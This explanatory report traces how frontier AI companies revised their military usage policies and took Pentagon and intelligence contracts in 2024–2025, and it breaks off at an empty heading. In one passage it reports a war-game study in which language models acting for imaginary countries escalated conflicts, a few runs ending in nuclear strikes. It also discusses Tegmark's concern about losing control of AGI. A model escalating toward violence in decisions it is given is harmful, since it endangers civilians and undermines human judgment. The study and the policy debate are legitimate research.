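# How frontier AI companies took up US defense and intelligence work, 2024–2025

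## What the companies' rules said before 2024, and how the US government buys AI

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The most relevant American ones here are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), and xAI (Grok). At the start of 2024, OpenAI's public rules still barred military use of its models. By the end of September 2025, all four companies held contracts worth up to $200 million each with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), and all four were offering their models to federal agencies for a dollar or less. Since that month, the administration has also called the department the Department of War.

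One common explanation for the companies' defense and intelligence work is that they were racing against China or each other. To test it, readers need to know something about the rules the companies started with and how the government buys software, because both affected who could sell what, and when.

### How a usage policy binds a customer

A usage policy is a company's published list of what customers may and may not do with its models. It has legal force because customers accept it as part of a contract. Under Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), anyone who used the company's products agreed to follow the terms and a separate acceptable use policy, and a breach ended the agreement automatically, without notice. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) also listed milder remedies: a warning, a change to the product's safety settings, and suspension.

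If a customer accepted supplemental terms that conflicted with the standard ones, the supplemental terms took precedence. Under the current version of its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may sign contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI noted in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) that express permissions in its agreements continue to apply. The public policies therefore show the default rules but may reveal nothing about what a particular agency has negotiated. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker argues that frontier AI companies have no coherent policy on military use, and that vague, often-changed rules let their leaders keep their options open.

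A usage policy is separate from a refusal, in which a model declines a request because of its training or safeguards. A model may refuse a task that an analyst's contract permits, or comply with a request that the policy forbids. A government customer that wants fewer limits may therefore need changes to both the contract and the model.

### What the agencies wanted

Military and intelligence agencies collect more text and imagery than their staff can read. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets maps and satellite images for the armed forces and spy agencies. Phillip Chudoba of the agency told a conference in March 2023 that he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things a human analyst might not have thought of. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reported his remarks, along with similar interest from the CIA's director of AI and a senior Pentagon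 research official. Agencies also wanted help translating foreign documents and intercepted communications, drafting plans, writing code and defending networks.

Much of the demand was for more routine work. Pentagon staff have to comply with regulations too long for anyone to read in full, and a language model can produce a passable summary in seconds. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, the Army has used generative AI to draft purchasing documents and to turn presidential orders on aid to Ukraine into entries in its equipment-tracking system.

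The Pentagon studied generative AI for well over a year before giving its use qualified approval. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima inside its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the office that later signed the 2025 contracts. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) described widespread opportunities in both operations and administration, but also reported that models made things up, could not explain their answers, had security holes, and were hard to test. CDAO also worried that employees would type sensitive material into commercial chatbots, and wanted to expand two experimental in-house chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, as a safer alternative.

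### Google and Project Maven

Google faced a dispute over military work well before ChatGPT existed. In September 2017 it signed a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The software would classify images, labeling cars, buildings and people, as the reporter Kate Conger explained in PBS's *Amid pressure from employees, Google drops Pentagon’s Project Maven account*. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal. Executives played the deal down as a $9 million contract, although The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

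Employees feared that the labels would help the military track and target people for drone strikes. In an internal letter of April 2018, they demanded a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology," according to Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven*. Almost 4,000 people signed. An unnamed source in The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees* said that the count later passed 6,400 and that at least 13 people resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Staff pressure has not had the same effect since. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*,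 judged that employees who objected to a new Pentagon deal had limited leverage.

In June 2018 Google published principles that gave the protesters less than they had asked for. The company promised not to build weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But it said it would keep working with militaries on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Maven itself might not have broken these rules, because software that labels a car in a video is not a weapon, though it may help somebody aim one. Google kept the weapons and surveillance pledges in place until February 2025.

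### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood at the end of 2023

OpenAI had the plainest rule. Its usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses and, separately, high-risk government decision-making. It was unclear how firmly the company meant to enforce the military ban. When The Intercept asked in 2023 what the ban meant for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a spokesperson replied with a link to the policy and declined to say more. The ban stayed on the page until January 10, 2024, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

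Microsoft, a large defense contractor that had invested a reported $13 billion in OpenAI, also sold OpenAI's models. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) revealed that in 2023 Microsoft proposed that the Pentagon use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help build software for military operations. The proposal doesn't show that the Pentagon bought the tool, but OpenAI's closest partner made it while OpenAI's own ban was still in force.

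Anthropic, by contrast, had no general ban on military customers. The policy it put into effect in September 2023 prohibited particular activities for all customers. They could not use Claude to design, market, help distribute or use weapons, or to gather information on a person or group to track or target them. Anthropic listed facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" under the second prohibition. An army payroll office could have used Claude without breaking these rules, but an intelligence agency would have had more trouble because much of its work is finding and following people.

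The difference in wording matters because a language model's skills are general. Summarizing reports is much the same task in a supply depot as in a targeting cell. A ban on military use covers both, but a ban on weapons covers only the targeting cell, and only if the ban is read broadly.

### Networks, Impact Levels and the need for a partner

Permission from the supplier is only half of what an agency needs. The other half is permission from the government's own security officials.

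The Pentagon keeps information of different sensitivity on different networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, SIPRNet carries traffic up to Secret, and separate networks carry more highly classified material. Companies mostly sell language models as cloud services, and the Pentagon assigns Impact Levels (ILs) to cloud services based on the data they may hold. The table is based on the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves cloud services for the Pentagon.

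| Level | Data | Security baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some low-sensitivity unclassified data | FedRAMP Moderate or High |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus Pentagon requirements |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High, plus Pentagon requirements |
| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | FedRAMP High, plus Pentagon requirements and controls for classified data |

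The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the underlying civilian standard for cloud security. An accredited outside assessor checks a cloud service against a set list of security controls, and other agencies can then reuse the result. For IL2, the Pentagon accepts a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization as it stands.

From IL4 upward, some part of the Pentagon must also sponsor the service. An assessor tests it against the additional requirements, and DISA reviews the findings and may grant a provisional authorization, which covers only that service. The office that wants to use the service must then accept the risk to its own data by granting a second approval, called an authority to operate.

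This is difficult for a company new to defense, which must find a sponsor inside the Pentagon before it can sell there at these levels. For IL6, it must also run the service on infrastructure separate from the rest of its business, and DISA allows only providers already under contract to a federal department to offer IL6 services.

AI companies usually avoid having to build and certify a secure data center first by putting their models in a cloud that is already authorized. If company A runs its software on company B's approved infrastructure, A inherits B's compliance for the layers that B operates, though DISA still assesses A's own application. This made firms with accredited systems valuable partners for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was better placed because it has its own cloud business with an IL5 authorization, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional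 Authorization*.

A search of contracts by company name will miss some of what the model makers supply through partnerships with other firms. In August 2024, Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir began offering defense and intelligence agencies a set of services built around OpenAI's GPT-4 in classified environments. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's work may not appear under its own name when another firm is the primary contractor.

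Some of the pressure to reduce these delays came from officials themselves. CDAO complained that purchasing processes designed for hardware held back generative AI, and that the approval system could not keep up with changes in the technology's security problems. It recommended provisional authorizations for language models across the main cloud providers, and licenses for frontier models on Pentagon systems.

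### Contracts, ceilings and obligated amounts

Ordinary federal purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules on matters such as competition, pricing and accounting. An other transaction agreement is a flexible contract for prototypes that is exempt from most of those rules. Congress permits these agreements under several conditions in section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code. One way to qualify is for a company outside the traditional defense industry to participate significantly in the project. If the Pentagon chose the supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same supplier a production contract without a new competition, so a modest prototype award can be worth more to a company than its dollar amount.

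The ceiling is the most that a contract may pay, and the obligated amount is what the government has legally committed so far. Suppose the Pentagon signs an agreement with a ceiling of $100 million and obligates $3 million on the first day. Six months later it likes the prototype and obligates another $12 million, but then its priorities change and it orders nothing more. The press will have reported a $100 million contract, but the government committed only $15 million, and the supplier has no claim to the other $85 million.

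Such gaps are normal. Breaking Defense noted that many of the Pentagon's large technology contracts guarantee only a small percentage of the headline value and leave the rest to options that the Pentagon may never use. A contract's ceiling shows roughly how much business the two sides thought possible, but it is a poor guide to what the company earned.

### Two kinds of race, and two things to hurry

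People use "race" to mean either the competition between the United States and China for the lead in AI or the competition among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other companies for capability, customers and standing.

The two motives can conflict. If a rival won a Pentagon contract, a company that cared only about the American lead over China would have some reason to be pleased, because the rival is on the same side, while a company racing its rivals would see it as a loss. Many actions, such as charging federal agencies very low prices, fit either motive, so evidence of which one is at work has to come from who moved first, how quickly the others followed, and whether anyone tried to keep competitors out.

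The risks also depend on whether the parties are racing to build AI or to adopt it. Racing to build means training more capable models sooner, and the usual safety worry is that developers will skimp on testing to finish first. Faster adoption puts existing models to work in more places, which has its own dangers, such as an analyst trusting a false summary, but does not by itself make any model more capable.

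CDAO's advice in December 2024 was mostly about adopting AI. It wanted the Pentagon to rely on commercial products and limit its own research to military tasks that those products could not handle. It argued for this in the language of a race between states, calling for adoption at the speed and scale "needed to drive U.S. advantage."

Building AI and adopting it are sometimes hard to separate. Income from agencies can help pay for training the next model, and contract language can make adopting sound like building. The Pentagon hired OpenAI in June 2025 to "develop prototype frontier AI," but a CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the work would involve prototypes of "agentic workflows," in which semi-autonomous assistants take over mundane tasks from staff.

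## January to June 2024: OpenAI drops its military ban and Anthropic writes exceptions

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI published a rewritten usage policy that no longer included its ban on "military and warfare." Five months later, Anthropic accommodated intelligence agencies by keeping its general rules and writing exceptions into contracts with particular agencies.

### OpenAI's old and new wording

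Until that day, OpenAI had prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm," listing "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. Outsiders took the ban literally. Three days before the change, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) described a war game in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for imaginary countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The researchers wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta categorically prohibited military applications, which was a fair reading of OpenAI's policy but not of Anthropic's. They argued that the results mattered anyway because other models might come without such rules.

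The new policy began with four rules for anyone using an OpenAI service. In the copy on WiredWhite's site, users must obey the law, must not use the service to harm themselves or others, must not use its output to harm others, and must not get around the safeguards. Within those limits, OpenAI wrote, people should have the flexibility to use its services as they see fit. The second rule listed "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm, alongside promoting suicide, injuring people, destroying property, and "unauthorized activities" that violate the security of a system. This was stricter than the old policy in one respect, since the old policy had named only the development of weapons.

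The table compares what the two versions meant for a military customer, reading the words in their ordinary sense.

| Use of OpenAI's models | Before January 10 | After January 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Ban | Ban |
| Using weapons | Ban, under "military and warfare" | Ban, by name |
| Army paperwork, purchasing and routine code | Ban | No ban |
| Cybersecurity tools for a Pentagon agency | Unclear, according to OpenAI | No ban |
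| Analysis that helps commanders choose targets | Ban | Unclear |
| Breaking into an enemy's network on government orders | Ban | Unclear, because the rule covers only "unauthorized" activities |

Most of the new business was routine work. The Information noted that the military could now use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data or write software, and called defense technology a lucrative market.

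The new policy was hardest to apply to work that supported the use of weapons indirectly. When The Intercept asked whether the rule against harm covered all military use, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say, and answered only that the listed harms were off limits to everyone, including the military. That answer did little to settle whether an intelligence officer could have a model summarize reports on a building that a colleague might later decide to bomb. The officer would not be using a weapon in the everyday sense, but the summary might help someone else use one. Nobody had needed to decide this under the old policy, which banned military use.

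### Two explanations in four days

OpenAI removed the ban without announcing it. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 revision in a single line, about clearer wording and more guidance for specific services. The Intercept noticed the deletion and reported it on January 12.

In his first explanation, Felix wrote that OpenAI had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, particularly because everyday users could now build GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT. He gave the example of "Don't harm others," which he described as broad but easy to grasp.

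OpenAI gave a second explanation after the article came out, in a statement that Engadget added on January 14 to its story *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The company said that some national security uses fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on tools to secure the open source software that industry and critical infrastructure depend on. OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work, and that it had changed the policy to provide clarity "and the ability to have these discussions." In the same statement, it ruled out communications surveillance, which was not among the examples in the four general rules.

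### Do the reasons fit the text?

The first explanation has some support. OODA Loop noted that OpenAI opened its GPT Store, a marketplace for customized chatbots, on the day of the change. The company was therefore about to have many more amateur builders who needed readable rules. The new policy also dropped more than the military ban. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers from several American universities and companies, compared OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 policies line by line. It found that the newer one had less detail on system security and some kinds of fraud, and no longer mentioned depictions of violence. It suggested that the removal of the military category might reflect a change of focus or of legal strategy.

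But OpenAI simplified selectively. The same comparison found that the new policy covered political manipulation, interference with democracy, misrepresentation and defamation more fully than the old one. Of the 13 sets of company policies examined, only OpenAI's new one addressed deterring people from taking part in democracy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman 2024) catalogued the policies of 30 developers that spring and counted 46 distinct prohibited uses in OpenAI's. A list that long could also have included "military and warfare," which everyday users could easily have remembered.

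The DARPA explanation is better. The old policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, so it was unclear whether the ban covered all military activity or only the dangerous part. Fixing flaws in open source software carries no such risk, whoever pays for it.

Still, OpenAI could have solved the DARPA problem by adding one sentence permitting defensive cybersecurity. Instead it removed the whole category, which also opened the way to purchasing, planning, logistics and much intelligence work. It then declined to say how far the new rule reached, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for clarity. The phrase about being able to have discussions is probably the most informative part of the statement. OpenAI wanted to talk to national security customers, and the published ban made that difficult. Four days after the rewrite, the company described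 the DARPA work as already under way, so that work had very likely begun while the ban was still in force.

### Objections from outside

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the policy's wording was vague and raised questions about how OpenAI intended to enforce it. She also found the timing notable, given the use of AI systems to target civilians in Gaza.

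Her point about enforcement also applies to the old rule, since OpenAI had been no clearer about enforcement in 2023. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, which are difficult to enforce. He added that custom contracts with cloud providers and other distributors often contain their own use restrictions, and that outsiders don't know how far these alter the published policy. This uncertainty applied to OpenAI's models, which Microsoft also sold.

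The old ban was at least easy to check. If OpenAI had signed any contract with the Army, a journalist could have compared it with the policy and seen a conflict. After January 10, a contract alone no longer showed a violation. An outsider would have to know what the soldiers were doing with the model, which is close to impossible on a classified network.

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, objected to the distinction between weapons and other military work. She expected the new wording to let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as the application did not directly involve developing a weapon. She argued that it would be disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting platform while claiming no involvement in weapons, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Google's employees had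 made much the same complaint about Project Maven.

Suchman's argument is persuasive about targeting but less so about payroll, which is also part of the system that makes a weapon usable. Anyone who thinks a democratic country may have an army will want to draw a line somewhere between the two, and OpenAI had not said where it drew its own.

Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She complained that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. Language models are biased and make things up, she argued, so even lawful military use could mean imprecise operations and more civilian deaths. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, had made a similar point in November 2023, two months earlier, when she warned that most available AI products were not yet mature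 enough to meet the department's own ethical principles. The war game run by Rivera and colleagues gives Khlaaf's worry only limited experimental support, because its models acted without human oversight in a much simplified world and the researchers offered the results as a proof of concept.

### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic's new policy took effect on June 6, 2024. Anthropic added a clause on tailored government contracts that was not in the September 2023 version and is still in force today. The restrictions on surveillance and battlefield management remained for everyone else, and Anthropic added an explicit ban on finding content for a government to censor.

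Anthropic's weapons clause changed slightly. In 2023 it had told customers not to "utilize" weapons, while the June list prohibited producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them, but not using them. Anthropic probably did not intend to loosen its rules, since it still prohibited facilitating violence against people and soon afterwards described its rules as covering the use of weapons. But the weapons clause itself was narrower on this point than OpenAI's.

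Later that month Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described how the company was using its new power. Two of its models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were now available in Amazon's online marketplace for the US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work. For "carefully selected" agencies, Anthropic had written exceptions that allowed legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. It gave three examples:

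- combating human trafficking
- identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns
- giving advance warning of possible military activities, to allow time for diplomacy to prevent or deter them

The agencies needed exceptions because Anthropic's policy generally banned tracking people without their consent. The trafficking example was a modest step, since police could already analyze data to find missing people, including trafficking victims. Advance warning of military activity was a larger step. Anthropic presented it as an aid to diplomacy, and it may be, but a government that learns of an attack in advance can also strike first, and a supplier has little control over what officials do with an analysis once they have read it.

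All other restrictions remained, including those Anthropic named on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Domestic surveillance was not on Anthropic's list, but the exceptions did not permit it, because they covered only foreign intelligence and left the general ban on tracking people in place. Anthropic's later statement of the exceptions explicitly mentions domestic surveillance.

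The exceptions were also limited to models at AI Safety Level 2 on the scale Anthropic uses to grade how dangerous its models might be. Extending them to a more dangerous model would require a new decision.

### Deleting a rule and contracting around one

OpenAI changed the default for every military in the world at once. An armed force could sign up for any purpose that did not count as harm, and OpenAI had to notice and object if the customer went too far. Anthropic instead required an intelligence agency to ask before doing anything its policy prohibited, and an exception for one agency did not apply to others. Anthropic also had to decide in advance which kinds of work it would accept, a question OpenAI had avoided answering when The Intercept asked.

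OpenAI's new rule had one advantage over Anthropic's exceptions, which was that it was public. Anthropic published a description of its exceptions but not the contracts, so citizens who want to know what the CIA may do with Claude have to trust the company's summary. That summary introduces its examples with "such as," so they do not limit what an agency may do. Anthropic itself also judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

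OpenAI's change mostly allowed armed forces to use its models for ordinary work, much of which Anthropic had never prohibited. Anthropic's exceptions allowed intelligence agencies to do some work that its policy had clearly ruled out. Anthropic remained stricter on domestic surveillance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* later noted that OpenAI restricted the "unauthorized monitoring" of individuals, which might not exclude monitoring that the law allows, while Anthropic's restriction was broader and had fewer carve-outs.

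A list of exceptions also gives customers something to bargain over, because each new use requires a new negotiation. In 2026, Anthropic's refusal to widen its exceptions led to an open dispute with the Pentagon. Even so, OpenAI has since moved toward the same method. Since November 20, 2026, it has prohibited the use of its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence unless it reviews and approves the use. Each exception it grants covers one partner, one use and one set of conditions.

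The order of events is weak evidence of a race between the companies. OpenAI moved first and Anthropic followed within five months, as one would expect if Anthropic feared losing government customers to a rival. But Anthropic had no general military ban to drop, and it announced its exceptions when Claude became available in Amazon's government marketplaces. An agency shopping there would have had little use for a model it could not apply to intelligence, so an ordinary effort to sell Claude explains the timing about as well.

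### A former NSA director joins OpenAI's board

On June 13, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, had joined its board of directors. Nakasone had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, and US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. He had left government that February. He was first assigned to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all OpenAI projects.

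OpenAI gave cybersecurity as its reason for appointing Nakasone. It wanted help protecting its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also hoped he would help it work out how AI could detect cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The Associated Press (2024) quoted the company as saying that he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors."

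Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, reacted the next morning. Roytburg (2024) reported in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision* that Snowden told the public never to trust OpenAI or its products and called the appointment a "calculated betrayal" of everyone's rights. Snowden wrote that there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, but he did not state it. Roytburg also noted that OpenAI's new safety group replaced a safety team that the company had disbanded after several of the team's leaders quit.

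Snowden produced no evidence that the NSA would gain access to ChatGPT conversations, and a board seat does not by itself provide that access. OpenAI's stated reason for appointing Nakasone is believable, because he had spent years working against the kind of foreign intelligence service that might try to steal model weights. But he also knew the agencies that OpenAI now wanted to talk to, and he would be advising on the safety of any work it did for them. OpenAI's announcement did not mention either point or name the country whose spies it was worried about. OpenAI and Anthropic also did not mention China in the reasons they gave for changing their rules that year, and they began citing it in their public case for defense work only in the months that followed.

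## July to October 2024: the argument that democracies must lead in military AI

Between July and October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic began to explain their interest in national security by arguing that democracies need to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, and that AI companies ought to help them do so. Parts of the argument are spread across a newspaper article, a section of a long essay and a corporate statement, which differ a good deal in how much they claim.

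### An article, an essay and a statement

On July 25, The Washington Post published *Who will control the future of AI?* by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI widely. In the other, authoritarian governments use it to cement and expand their power. He saw "no third option." He wrote that the United States was ahead, but that China had said it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. If an authoritarian government took the lead, he argued, it would find new ways to spy on its own citizens, build cyberweapons, and force foreign companies to share their users' data. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

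Altman wanted better protection against the theft of model weights, far more data centers and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. He also wanted new international institutions, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a continuing dialogue with China. He did not mention military customers. He was mostly asking the government to support the industry, and more power plants would have helped OpenAI whether or not China was catching up. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety requirements, replied the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that better cybersecurity and export controls would not be enough.

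Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more explicit about force. In October he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay mainly about what AI could do for health, poverty and work. Its section on peace and governance describes a strategy he called the "entente." The physicist Max Tegmark quoted the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it.

Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly," and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than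 by fighting a superior opponent. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

On October 24, OpenAI (2024) made a similar argument and named some of its government customers. It wrote that democracies should keep the lead in AI development, and that countries with democratic values should understand how AI can "help protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict." The examples it gave were mild. OpenAI was already working with DARPA on cyber defense, with the Los Alamos National Laboratory on biology, and with the US Agency for International Development on paperwork. It said it might also help with logistics, translation, summaries, and studying and reducing civilian harm. Its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use against the company's rules and a new set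 of values.

### The argument in five steps

Together, the three texts support the following argument. The right-hand column marks which steps rely on powerful AI being near.

| | Claim | Does it depend on powerful AI being near? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Powerful AI may come soon. | Yes, this is the claim itself |
| 2 | It will give a decisive military advantage. | No |
| 3 | An authoritarian state could get it first. | No |
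| 4 | Supplying democratic governments lowers that risk. | Yes, for the models on sale in 2024 |
| 5 | So a safety-minded company should supply them. | Yes, for the strong version |

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats his 2024 definition of "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." In 2024 he thought some of its effects might begin as early as 2026, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024), an article for lawyers who work with electronic evidence.

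An authoritarian state could build powerful AI first whether the technology arrives soon or decades from now, though the risk may be lower if it arrives soon. The United States was ahead in 2024. In 2026, Amodei estimated that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period to fall within those years. If powerful AI takes twenty years instead, China has much longer to catch up. But if China did build it first, the United States would have less hope of recovering if that happened soon.

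The claim about supplying governments is the weakest part of the argument. Giving an American intelligence agency a language model does nothing to slow down a Chinese laboratory, though it could still help indirectly. Agencies that have spent two years approving, testing and using ordinary models should be quicker to use a powerful one when it arrives, and their payments could help the supplier build it. Both benefits matter much less if powerful AI is decades away rather than a few years away, because any particular model will be obsolete long before powerful AI arrives.

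A more modest argument works without any forecast. Democracies may defend themselves, better software helps them do so, and a company may therefore sell it to them. This is enough to support most of OpenAI's October statement, but it shows only that a company may sell to the Pentagon. The argument that a company worried about safety *should* do so also requires that something very dangerous is coming and that this supplier's help would make a difference. If a rival would sell the agency a similar model anyway, the company makes a difference only to the extent that its own model or terms are better.

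### What the government asked for

President Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, on the same day as OpenAI's statement. Its premise, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), was that advances at the frontier of AI would significantly affect national security "in the near future." Biden warned in the memorandum that without "responsible speed" the United States risked losing ground to "strategic competitors." The public text doesn't name them, but Hanna Dohmen, a research analyst at Georgetown University, wrote in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* that competition with China was an important part of the background.

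Biden gave agencies two kinds of work on frontier models. One was to find out how dangerous the models were. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, was to test at least two models before their release, if the developers agreed. It would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious actions on their own. The NSA was to build classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats.

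The other was to get the models into use. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to form a working group on buying AI. The group then had to recommend ways to speed up purchases and make them simple enough for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete. Biden told agencies to speed up the security approvals that AI needs before it can run on national security systems, and to look for ways to buy general-purpose models that several agencies could share. Agencies building or renovating computing facilities were to make them capable of running frontier AI where appropriate. These orders addressed several obstacles that had made OpenAI and Anthropic dependent on partners.

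The limits came in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or similar traits
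- infer people's emotions from data about them, unless there was a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry into the country
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader
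- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The list of prohibited uses is narrower than it looks. Two items forbid only what was already unlawful, and several others allow the use they describe under certain conditions. Choosing targets is not on the list. The White House left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. A second list covered "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military action, or labeling someone a suspected terrorist. For these, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep a person accountable, though it could seek a waiver.

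OpenAI welcomed the package as an important step forward and wrote that it opened up the potential for more national security work. With the framework in place, the company could point to government rules on military AI as well as its own. It had lacked that option in January, when it declined to explain how far its own rule against harm reached.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Tegmark objected mainly to "scaling quickly," which he called "nerd-code" for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He argued that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety to finish first. Nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so even the winner would lose control of it. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an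 ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, both sides lose if either finishes.

If he is right, a democracy getting powerful AI first is no comfort, and a strategy meant to reduce the danger from China increases a greater one. He wanted the United States and China each to adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest. Development of "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, could go ahead at full speed, while AGI would wait until its developers could show that they could control it.

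One reply is that the contest was already under way, since China had announced its 2030 goal well before Altman wrote his article. He didn't start the race, but articles like his could still intensify it. An official in Beijing who read about "robust military superiority" would have had a reasonable argument for a bigger budget. The effect is hard to measure because China had plenty of other reasons to invest in AI.

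A reader who responded to Tegmark's post identified the deeper disagreement, which is over whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. Amodei thinks both dangers are real. In 2026, he rejected the view that AI will inevitably turn on people, but accepted that it might. He was more worried that a lead in AI could compound, because each generation can help build the next, and he wanted to make sure that no authoritarian country reached that stage first. He also argued that defending against AI-guided drones and cyberattacks would require comparably powerful AI, which implies that holding back alone is dangerous too.

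Amodei and Tegmark later came closer on regulation. In 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the most capable models undergo mandatory outside testing, and that the government have the power to block any that posed unacceptable risks, including loss of control. He wanted the democratic coalition to coordinate these rules and gradually admit any country willing to meet its standards. But Tegmark's standards would apply to the development of AGI as well as its release, whereas Amodei would let companies keep building while the tests improved.

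Tegmark's objection applies much less to selling existing models to the military. He counted current military AI as tool AI, reasoning that commanders don't want to lose control of their technology. A contract to summarize intelligence reports would worry him only if the money or political support it brought sped up work on AGI.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

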